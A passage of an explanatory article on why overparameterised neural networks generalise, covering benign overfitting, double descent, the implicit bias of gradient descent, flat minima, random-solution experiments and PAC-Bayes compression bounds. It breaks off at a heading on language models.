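The conditions for benign overfitting depend on whether the inputs have finitely or infinitely many dimensions. If there are infinitely many and the input distribution stays fixed as data accumulate, the variances along them must fall at almost exactly the right rate. For example, $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ works but $1/k^2$ does not. The conditions are much looser with finitely many dimensions. A little independent noise on every feature is then enough, if there are far more features than examples. Bartlett and colleagues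 regard this as the typical case, but they say their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks because its proof needs a kind of independence that network features lack. The result may be fragile in other ways too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that, when the learner minimises a different measure of weight size, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse.

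Overfitting is *tempered* if the excess error settles at a finite value above zero, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit. The single-nearest-neighbour rule with 10% wrong labels is tempered, because its true error stays at 18% however much data it has, while the best possible error is 10%. Regression on independent features is tempered at $g = 2$ and catastrophic at $g = 1$. The dividing line can depend on small details of the problem. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) shows that when one direction is much stronger than the rest, overfitting can go from tempered to catastrophic depending on how strong that direction is and whether the target depends on it.

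Real networks trained on noisy labels appear to show tempered overfitting. In the experiments with partly random CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. If the overfitting had been benign, the error on clean images would have stayed close to its original level. This is still an inference, because the training sets had a fixed size and the terms "benign" and "tempered" describe what happens as the amount of data grows.

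### Tuning the peak away

Practitioners rarely train without regularisation, and in linear regression a well-chosen amount of it removes the peak. Ridge regression adds to the training error a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which stops the learner from using a weight of 100 to fit noise of size 1. With the best $\lambda$ at each size, the excess error for independent features rises smoothly through the threshold, from 0.7 at 50 features to 1.6 at 90, 2.0 at 110, 3.1 at 200 and 4.6 at 1,000. Hastie and colleagues prove that tuned ridge regression beats the smallest-weight solution at every ratio of features to examples in this setting, and that cross-validation finds the right penalty.

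For independent features, the peak in test error comes from requiring the model to fit the training data perfectly. Past the peak, a perfect fit can be harmless. When a few hidden factors drive the features and there are many more features than examples, the best regularisation penalty shrinks to zero, and interpolating the training data does not increase test error.

Early stopping has a similar effect in networks. Nakkiran and colleagues report that most of their peaks disappear if training stops at the best moment, and they never saw more data increase test error when it did. However, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise still had a peak. Weight decay at a fixed strength also failed to remove the peak from convolutional networks trained with 20% label noise, but nobody had tuned the strength for each network size.

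Averaging also flattens the peak, which is further evidence that variance causes it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that combining several networks helped greatly near the threshold. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) compares single networks with an average over eight runs of a noisy form of gradient descent, which samples many plausible networks. With 20% label noise, test loss showed the usual peak for the single networks but not for the average. The paper attributes much of the peak to the difference between using one best-fitting network and averaging over all the plausible ones. The peak also persisted with completely random labels, which supports this explanation because the other main candidate in the paper's analysis is then zero by construction.

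### Counting parameters differently

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the double descent curve for decision trees joins two curves with different horizontal axes. Belkin and colleagues produced it by adding leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then adding more trees and averaging their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied each quantity separately, more leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and more trees only reduced the error. Switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier moves the peak or removes it.

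Curth and colleagues find that linear regression also has two quantities to vary, though it seems to have only one. For $p > n$, the smallest-weight solution is equivalent to compressing the $p$ features into $n$ combinations without using the targets, then running ordinary regression on those combinations. Adding features beyond the threshold therefore improves the combinations while the number of fitted weights stays at $n$. By alternating between adding fitted weights and adding features to the combinations, the researchers could produce as many peaks in test error as they liked, wherever they liked.

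They then replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters, based on how a model uses the training labels when it predicts for new inputs. This number stops rising past the threshold, and the error curve plotted against it looks something like a U again. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies this measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and finds that larger networks do not necessarily behave in a more complex way on unseen images. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. It reports that among networks with almost no training loss, this number closely follows test performance. Wilson uses this result to argue that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning.

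The objection seems decisive for trees, because the two halves of the curve come from different methods. It is weaker for the network experiments, where only the width changed. Someone deciding whether to double a network's width also has to use the raw parameter count, since the effective count is available only after training. The re-plotted curves do show that a large interpolating model can be simple in the sense that matters for new inputs, so its low test error need not contradict the older theory.

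Test error can have more than one peak. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes networks with one peak where the number of examples equals the number of inputs and another where it equals the number of parameters. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix* attributes the single peak in the standard theory to the assumption that all the data come from one well-behaved distribution. In its experiments with 100 examples, adding copies of the data with their features shuffled in small blocks produced additional peaks. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) develops a theory for data from mixed sources that includes several of the earlier multi-peak results as special cases.

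### Does it matter in practice?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent is an edge case. It generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because ordinary training includes enough regularisation to suppress it. They conclude that explaining the peak for its own sake is worth little, but that double descent remains useful as a test for general theories. They also credit it with prompting researchers to re-examine memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off.

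The effective-complexity hypothesis also predicts no peak for any model, however large, that never comes close to fitting its training data. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need around a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, with its million images and thousand classes. That estimate looks too high, since an Inception network with far fewer parameters fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels. Belkin and colleagues also warned that the peak is narrow, so a study that tries only a few network sizes can miss it.

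Few reports of this second fall in test error come from applied work. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* finds only a few in drug discovery, one of which involves NeuralDock, a network with 46 million parameters and roughly 2,000 training examples. In practice, a model that can only just fit its training data can probably be improved by regularising it, averaging several copies of it or making it much larger.

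Theorists are interested in networks past the peak in test error, where many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but only some predict well. In linear regression, they know exactly which of these settings training produces. For networks that learn their own features, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete theory of double descent "remains elusive".

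## Why does training find solutions that generalise?

When a network has many more parameters than training examples, infinitely many settings usually fit the training set, and some of them are useless on new inputs. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) studied LeNet, a small convolutional network, on two-class image tasks with at most 32 training examples. They point out that some settings of its more than 10,000 parameters classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, though ordinary training does not end at such a setting.

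One possible reason is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Another is the architecture, which may make solutions that generalise far more common than those that don't. Ordinary training combines both, so the most useful experiments change one and keep the other fixed. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a theory but acknowledge that no unified framework yet explains why networks learn so well.

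### What gradient descent prefers

Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, with input $x = (2, 1)$ and target $y = 5$. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit it perfectly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (5, −5). The gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = 2\,(2w_1 + w_2 - 5)\,(2, 1)$$

which is always a multiple of the input (2, 1). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), halving the remaining distance each time. It ends at (2, 1). The squares of these weights add up to 5, the smallest sum of any perfect fit. For (2.5, 0) the sum is 6.25, and for (0, 5) it is 25.

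The preference for small weights arises because gradient descent started at zero and could move only along the training input. The loss does not penalise large weights. Started from (1, −2), the same procedure ends at (3, −1), the perfect fit nearest to that point. In linear regression generally, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to where it started (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). A preference that is not written into the loss is called an implicit bias.

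Weights that fit the training data perfectly can still give different predictions for new inputs. The input (1, −2) is at right angles to the training input, so the data contain no information about it. The weights (2, 1) predict 0 there, while (0, 5) predicts −10. A prediction of 0 may be good or bad depending on the task, and the peak at the interpolation threshold shows that the smallest-weight fit can be very bad.

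### Margins

In classification, the loss usually has no minimum at finite weights. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ and a weight vector $w$, a common choice is the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$. If a flat boundary separates the two classes, scaling up weights that separate them keeps lowering this loss without changing any predicted class. The weights therefore grow forever during training, and only their direction can converge.

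Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because an example's influence on the gradient falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so in the end only the nearest examples affect the direction. When the weight vector has length 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about $e^{-10}$ to the gradient and one at distance 2 about $e^{-20}$, which is about 22,000 times less.

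The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\ln T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, and dividing it by ten takes $10^{30}$. However, Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that much shorter training already gives a large enough margin on most examples. This nearly completes the explanation for linear classifiers, because gradient descent finds a large margin if the data allow one, and older theorems show that a classifier with a large margin generalises.

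The results for deep networks are weaker. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), Lyu and Li considered networks in which multiplying all parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$, for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections (links that bypass layers) and no biases after the first layer. Once the loss is small enough, the direction of the parameters $\theta$ approaches a stationary point of the problem

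$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } y_i f(x_i; \theta) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but need not be one. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases it is not even a local optimum. The margin in this problem is also measured relative to the size of the parameters, so a large margin need not mean that the images are far from the boundary. Vardi adds that it is unclear whether the margin-based guarantees for deep networks are tight enough to apply to realistic training sets.

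Later work covers more kinds of networks and optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to networks without the scaling property. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) studied steepest descent, a family of methods that differ in how they measure the size of a step. Each method has its own kind of margin, which starts to grow once the network classifies all its training data correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) examines margins for two optimisers in current use.

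The architecture also affects which solution gradient descent finds, even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Vardi describes this for linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so they can compute only linear functions. With fully connected layers, gradient descent approaches the usual maximum-margin boundary. With layers that only rescale each feature separately, it tends towards boundaries that use few of the input features. That tendency can disappear if training starts from large weights and stops at some fixed small loss.

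### Flat and sharp solutions

A solution is *flat* if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the training loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. A common measure of sharpness is the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most. Flatness could help a network generalise because the loss on new examples is a slightly different function of the parameters from the training loss. If the two minima are a short distance apart, a flat solution's loss on new examples will still be close to its minimum.

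Gradient descent with large steps can't settle at a sharp solution. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the displacement from the solution and $h$ is the curvature. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$, so $w$ moves away from the solution if $h > 2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent therefore leaves any solution with a curvature above 20.

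Experiments also support a link between flatness and generalisation. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews a 2016 finding by Keskar and colleagues that training with large batches led to sharper solutions and higher test error than training with small ones. It also mentions a 2019 comparison in which measures based on flatness seemed the most promising for predicting generalisation.

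In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network without changing its predictions. For example, take the two-weight network $f(x) = a \max(bx, 0)$, with squared-error loss and one training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. All positive weights with $ab = 1$ fit the example perfectly and compute the same function, so they have the same true error. But the largest curvature of the loss is $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(0.1, 10)$. Peleg and Hein (2024) explain in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that multiplying the weights of any layer in a ReLU network without biases by a positive number only rescales the output. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing another by 10 therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

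One reply is to measure flatness relative to the size of the weights. Raising $a$ by 0.1 changes the output at $x = 1$ from 1 to 1.1 at the solution (1, 1), and from 1 to 2 at (0.1, 10). Raising $a$ by 10% gives 1.1 at both. Another reply is that training may never reach the artificially sharp solutions. In this example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so from (0.5, 0.5) it ends at (1, 1), the flattest solution. With a step size of 0.1, it also couldn't stay near (0.1, 10), because the curvature there is far above the stability limit of 20.

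These replies defend a version of the flatness explanation, but the objection does show that raw curvature can't be what makes a network generalise. Flatness is not always sufficient either. When the label depends on whether two input bits differ, all the flattest solutions provably generalise among two-layer ReLU networks without biases. If the first layer has biases, at least one of the flattest solutions fails on every unseen input.

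### Training without randomness

Many researchers have credited the noise that random batches add to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by computing every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a ResNet-18, using random crops and flips of the images in every run in this table:

| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
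|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping limits how far one update can move the parameters. The penalty comes from earlier theoretical work, which showed that SGD with step size $\eta$ and $k$ batches approximately minimises

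$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|\nabla L_j(w)\|^2$$

where $L$ is the loss on the whole training set and $L_j$ the loss on batch $j$. SGD thus favours parameters at which the loss is nearly level on each batch separately. Geiping and colleagues added this term to the loss explicitly, using fixed blocks of images in place of random batches.

Most of the original 20-point deficit came from poor optimisation. With longer training and clipping, the full-batch network reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its test error was still about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. The penalty and larger steps closed the remaining gap. Adding the penalty to SGD hardly improved its accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has this preference. The researchers also replaced the random crops and flips with ten fixed variants of each image, so only the initial weights were random. Full-batch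 training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

Noise is therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. But the optimiser may still matter, because the full-batch method generalised as well as SGD only after the researchers had given it a similar bias.

### Choosing solutions at random

A more drastic test is to train without gradients. In guess-and-check training, the computer draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. This procedure does not favour some fitting solutions over others. If the networks it keeps generalise, solutions that generalise must fill most of the space of fitting solutions. This claim is called the volume hypothesis.

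In a space with many dimensions, a slightly wider region can have a vastly larger volume. If the region around a good solution is 10% wider than the region around a bad one along each of 10,000 parameters, its volume is $1.1^{10{,}000}$ times larger, or about $10^{414}$. Flat solutions would then be easy to find simply because they take up more room.

Chiang and colleagues tried guess-and-check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. These networks had similar test accuracy to networks trained with SGD, and did much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. They acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the randomly drawn solutions have higher losses.

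Peleg and Hein found that the choice of starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large. They produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network fits its examples, and training stalls. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% from this start, and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class a ReLU network predicts. Starting SGD from the guess-and-check networks also improved almost all of them.

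On this task, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, a random solution that fits 16 images gives about 83%, and SGD gives 96%. The architecture must account for the improvement from 50% to about 83%, since guess-and-check has no other source of bias, and the further improvement to 96% comes from the optimiser.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening it improved SGD but barely changed guess-and-check, and the probability that a random network fitted the data stayed the same. SGD also found larger margins in wider networks. So the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These experiments used very few training images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

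Theoretical work provides evidence against a general rule about depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues analysed matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. In this model, guess-and-check falls to chance level as width grows but becomes perfect as depth grows. The width result agrees with Peleg and Hein that SGD's advantage can be real, but the depth result is the opposite of what they saw on images.

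Guess-and-check takes too many attempts to be practical for realistic training sets. Coin tosses match 16 labels from two classes once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further example doubles that number. Guessing with networks can take fewer attempts, but the number still rises exponentially. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that search near the best solution so far. They again found accuracy similar to SGD's, though they concede that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* similarly reports that 13 optimisers, two of which used no gradients, all generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

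### A guarantee for random solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that randomly chosen solutions can generalise. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with $D$ layers of $W$ units and real-valued weights between $-M$ and $M$. The learner picks uniformly at random among all parameter settings that fit the $n$ training examples to within a tolerance $\tau$. Earlier results of this kind required weights from a discrete set or particular types of network.

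The theorem assumes that the training labels are correct and that some smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ units, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$ on all possible inputs. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random solution is off by more than $\tau$ is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of inputs and outputs. In other words, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and the number needed grows with the product of the two networks' sizes, counted in units. Classical theory would use the VC dimension of the large network, which is roughly $W^2D^2$. For a large network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a small one with 2 layers of 10, $W^2D^2$ is 100 million and $wdWD$ is 200,000. The learner doesn't need to know the size of the small network, or even look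 for it.

The proof shows that one small network yields an enormous number of large ones that behave almost identically. In a large network with 1,000 units per layer, 10 units in each layer can hold a copy of the small network, with any extra layers passing its results along. The other 990 units have strongly negative biases and receive almost no input from the copy, so they always output zero. The weights leading out of these silent units are multiplied by zero, so about 99% of the weights in each layer can have any value. The remaining weights need not be exact either, because small changes to them hardly affect the output.

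Only about $wWD$ parameters are therefore constrained. If a random draw satisfies each constraint with probability $1/q$, it satisfies all of them with probability about $q^{-wWD}$. A network with true error above $t$ fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, as in the finite-class bound. Once $tn$ is well above $wWD \ln q$, networks with true error above $t$ make up a negligible share of those that fit the examples. The factor $d$ comes from $\ln q$, because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer.

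Madhow and Wang also cover the case where someone alters up to $m$ training labels by a limited amount. The rate becomes $W(wD + m)d/n$, again up to logarithmic factors, and the error is still measured against the true function. This version needs larger weights, some spare width, and inputs that are not too concentrated. The small network no longer fits the training set, so the proof adds a component that produces a narrow spike at each altered example without changing the other training outputs. The random solution need not contain this component.

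If a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound does not fall to zero, and in one version it is of order $W\varepsilon$. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the guarantee is weak. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, $W\varepsilon$ is 10, which makes the bound vacuous. Even with correct labels, the bound gets worse as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why widening a network helps SGD. Madhow and Wang consider the main limitation to be that their learner is unrealistic. The theorem does show that an architecture can favour functions that small networks can express, without any help from the optimiser.

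### A preference for simple functions

In 2019 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that deep learning generalises because random parameters usually produce simple functions. Even a single unit shows this effect. Suppose the unit outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and "no" otherwise, where each input is 0 or 1 and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It gives the same output for all four possible inputs with probability 13/24, or about 54%. Only two of the 16 ways to label those inputs are constant, so the probability would be 12.5% if all 16 were equally likely.

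Weighting all parameter settings equally therefore weights functions very unequally. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to guess-and-check because it assumes equal weight on every function. How unequal the weights are depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues disappear if one replaces their network with an "unbiased learner", an architecture without the usual preference for simple functions.

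The polynomial that Wilson fitted, with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$, shows how a very flexible model can still prefer simple functions. The model is $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, and training minimises

$$\text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Suppose a polynomial of degree 15 has to fit the training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. The first point forces $w_0 = 0$ and the second forces the other 15 weights to add up to 1. An equal penalty on all the weights makes each of those 15 equal to 1/15, and the prediction at $x = 2$ is 4,369. With $\gamma = 10$, the weights are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and the prediction is 2.25, close to the 2 that a straight line would give. A third training point at (2, 2) would bring the polynomial closer to a straight line, while training points that lie on a curve would make it bend.

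Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because it ranks the solutions without excluding any. In an experiment with three target functions of different complexity, a degree-15 polynomial with such a penalty matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every training set size. A soft bias can even replace a built-in rule. Wilson cites evidence that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, whose design is supposed to ensure this consistency. The polynomial's penalty is explicit, but in a network the corresponding preference has to come from the architecture and the optimiser.

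### Telling the explanations apart

The polynomial also shows why the optimiser and the architecture are hard to separate. A preference for small weights favours simple functions only if the architecture represents simple functions with small weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is the equal-penalty solution that predicts 4,369. If each feature $x^j$ is replaced with $x^j/10^{j/2}$, the model can represent exactly the same functions, but the same gradient descent finds the solution that predicts 2.25.

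The explanations overlap in other ways too. A flat solution has many near-equivalent neighbours, so it occupies a large volume. Madhow and Wang's theorem relies on this, since it requires a small network that tolerates small changes to its weights. All the explanations also require the learner to favour the true function.

If volume were the whole explanation, extra width should help SGD no more than it helps guess-and-check, but on small image tasks it clearly helps SGD more. Testing this on realistic training sets would require a way to sample evenly from the solutions that fit the data without relying on random guessing. Another test would be to train the "unbiased learner" with SGD. If it generalised on ordinary images, that would show that the optimiser can supply a useful bias without the architecture's preference for simple functions. To test flatness, researchers would have to vary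 a measure of it that does not depend on the scale of the weights, while keeping the margin and the complexity of the function fixed.

Peleg and Hein suggest another test. When they trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well, so good weights exist even in a narrow network. Those weights also fit any 16 of the 400 images, but SGD doesn't find them when trained on only those 16. If another optimiser could find them from the same 16 images, that would show that the extra width mainly compensates for a weakness of SGD.

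## Can the gap be predicted or guaranteed from the trained network?

The finite-class bound, which was 19 for a CIFAR-10 network, does not account for any tendency of training to produce some classifiers rather than others. A bound can include such a preference if someone specifies it before seeing the data, usually as a prior that gives each classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1.

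### Weighting the classifiers

The finite-class proof allows each of the $M$ classifiers an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$. Suppose instead that classifier $h$ gets the share $P(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$L_D(h) \leq L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

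Wilson calls this the countable-hypothesis bound because it also works for an infinite list of classifiers. With equal weights of $1/M$, it reduces to the finite-class bound. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid, provided that nobody adjusts the prior after seeing the training data.

Any way of storing classifiers as computer files defines a prior that gives a classifier whose file is $b$ bits long the weight $2^{-b}$. (These weights add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another, which takes only a few extra bits to ensure.) The penalty $\ln(1/P(h))$ is then $b \ln 2$, so even a network with a billion parameters has a small penalty if it compresses well.

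Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, imagine an ImageNet network that gets 10% of its training images and 30% of its test images wrong, and that someone has compressed to 30 KiB, or 245,760 bits. With 1,281,167 training images, the bound is

$$0.10 + \sqrt{\frac{245{,}760 \times \ln 2}{2 \times 1{,}281{,}167}} \approx 0.36$$

so the true error is at most about 36%. A sharper version of the bound replaces the square root with the relative entropy between two error rates,

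$$\mathrm{kl}(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

and takes the largest true error $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(L_S(h)\,\|\,p)$ is at most the penalty divided by $n$. In this example it gives about 32%, which is very close to the test error. The example is hypothetical, though. The ImageNet network that Zhou and colleagues actually compressed had an effective size of 350 KiB.

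### From one network to a distribution over networks

Describing one exact set of weights often takes more bits than necessary, because many nearby settings work equally well. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to 1,024 classifiers, so naming one takes 10 bits. If any of 64 equally good ones will do, narrowing the choice to those 64 takes only 4 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, build this saving into the guarantee. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a distribution $Q$ over classifiers, which may depend on the training data, and limit the average true error of a classifier drawn from it:

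$$E_{h \sim Q}[L_D(h)] \leq E_{h \sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over draws from $Q$. In the example it is $\ln(1{,}024/64) = 4\ln 2$, or 4 bits. If $Q$ always picks the same classifier $h$, the penalty is $\ln(1/P(h))$ again. Adding noise to the weights of a flat solution barely raises its training error, so $Q$ can be broad around it, which lowers the penalty.

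Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds they knew of for networks with far more parameters than training examples. The networks learned to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy first trained fully connected networks with SGD, then gave every weight a normal distribution and adjusted the means and spreads by gradient descent to minimise the bound itself. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the penalty depended on how far the weights had moved from those values.

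For a network with 471,000 parameters, the penalty was about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 parameters, and the bound on the true error was 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. After training on random labels, the penalty was about 39 times as large and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

These bounds apply to a noisy network that draws new weights for every prediction, not to the network that SGD produced. The noisy version of the 471,000-parameter network had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the original. The bound was nearly five times the noisy version's test error.

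### Compressing the trained network

Zhou and colleagues started from ordinary compression software. They kept 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, stored each as one of 16 values, and subtracted some bits from the file size to allow for the network's tolerance of noise. The resulting size of 6.23 KiB gave an upper bound of 46% on the error rate for MNIST with all ten digits. For an ImageNet network designed to be small, the bound was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing.

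They also proved a converse, that if a training procedure overfits heavily, the networks it produces must, on average, take many bits to describe, because they contain information about which examples were in the training set. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, networks could lose half their weights without harm, even when all the training labels were random. When more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster in networks trained with more random labels.

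Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible during training. They wrote its full list of parameters as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A w$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only $w$. Anyone who has the random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $A$, so the file needs to contain only $w$, which the researchers rounded to a few values and compressed further. They chose the length of $w$ separately for each task to get the best bound. LeNet-5 came down to 0.38 KB.

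| Source | Data | What the bound certifies | Bound on error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Network with noisy weights | 16.1% to 22.3% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | Compressed network with noisy weights | 46% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Compressed network with noisy weights | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | Network trained through $w$ and rounded | 11.6% | 90% |
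| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Network trained through $w$ and rounded | 58.2% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | Network trained through $w$ and rounded | 93.5% | 99.9% |

The bounds depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones, because neighbouring pixels no longer belonged together. The effect of network size is less clear. Wilson cites this work for bounds that get tighter as networks grow, but Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation that their bounds are tighter for models with fewer parameters.

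### Why the same paper yields both 58.2% and 16.6%

Wilson quotes a bound of 16.6% from Lotfi and colleagues for CIFAR-10, while the table lists 58.2%. Both figures are in their paper, and they differ because they use different priors. For the lower figure, the researchers split the training images into two parts. They trained a network normally on the first part, chose a prior that favours networks close to that one, and computed the bound on the second part only. The bound is valid because the second part played no role in choosing the prior.

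But nearly all the learning then happens before the bound applies. Lotfi and colleagues found that the final network hardly differed from the one at the centre of the prior, so the penalty almost vanished and the bound became an ordinary check on held-out images. They write that a bound of this kind is "no explanation for generalization at all" if it is no better than such a check.

Wilson uses the 16.6% figure to argue that established theory already accounts for generalisation in large networks, but doesn't mention how the prior was chosen. The figure that supports this argument is 58.2%, which shows that a short description guarantees some generalisation on CIFAR-10 but leaves most of the networks' accuracy unexplained.

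Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, question even the bounds that use no data in the prior. They split such bounds into the training error of the compressed network and the penalty for its size. The training error was large and rose with the number of training examples until it was close to the test error, while the penalty hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound mainly measures how much accuracy is lost in compression. The constant penalty may partly result from their set-up, since a list $w$ of fixed length takes up roughly the same space however many examples there are. The large training error is the more serious problem, because the original networks fit their training data almost perfectly.

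### Language models

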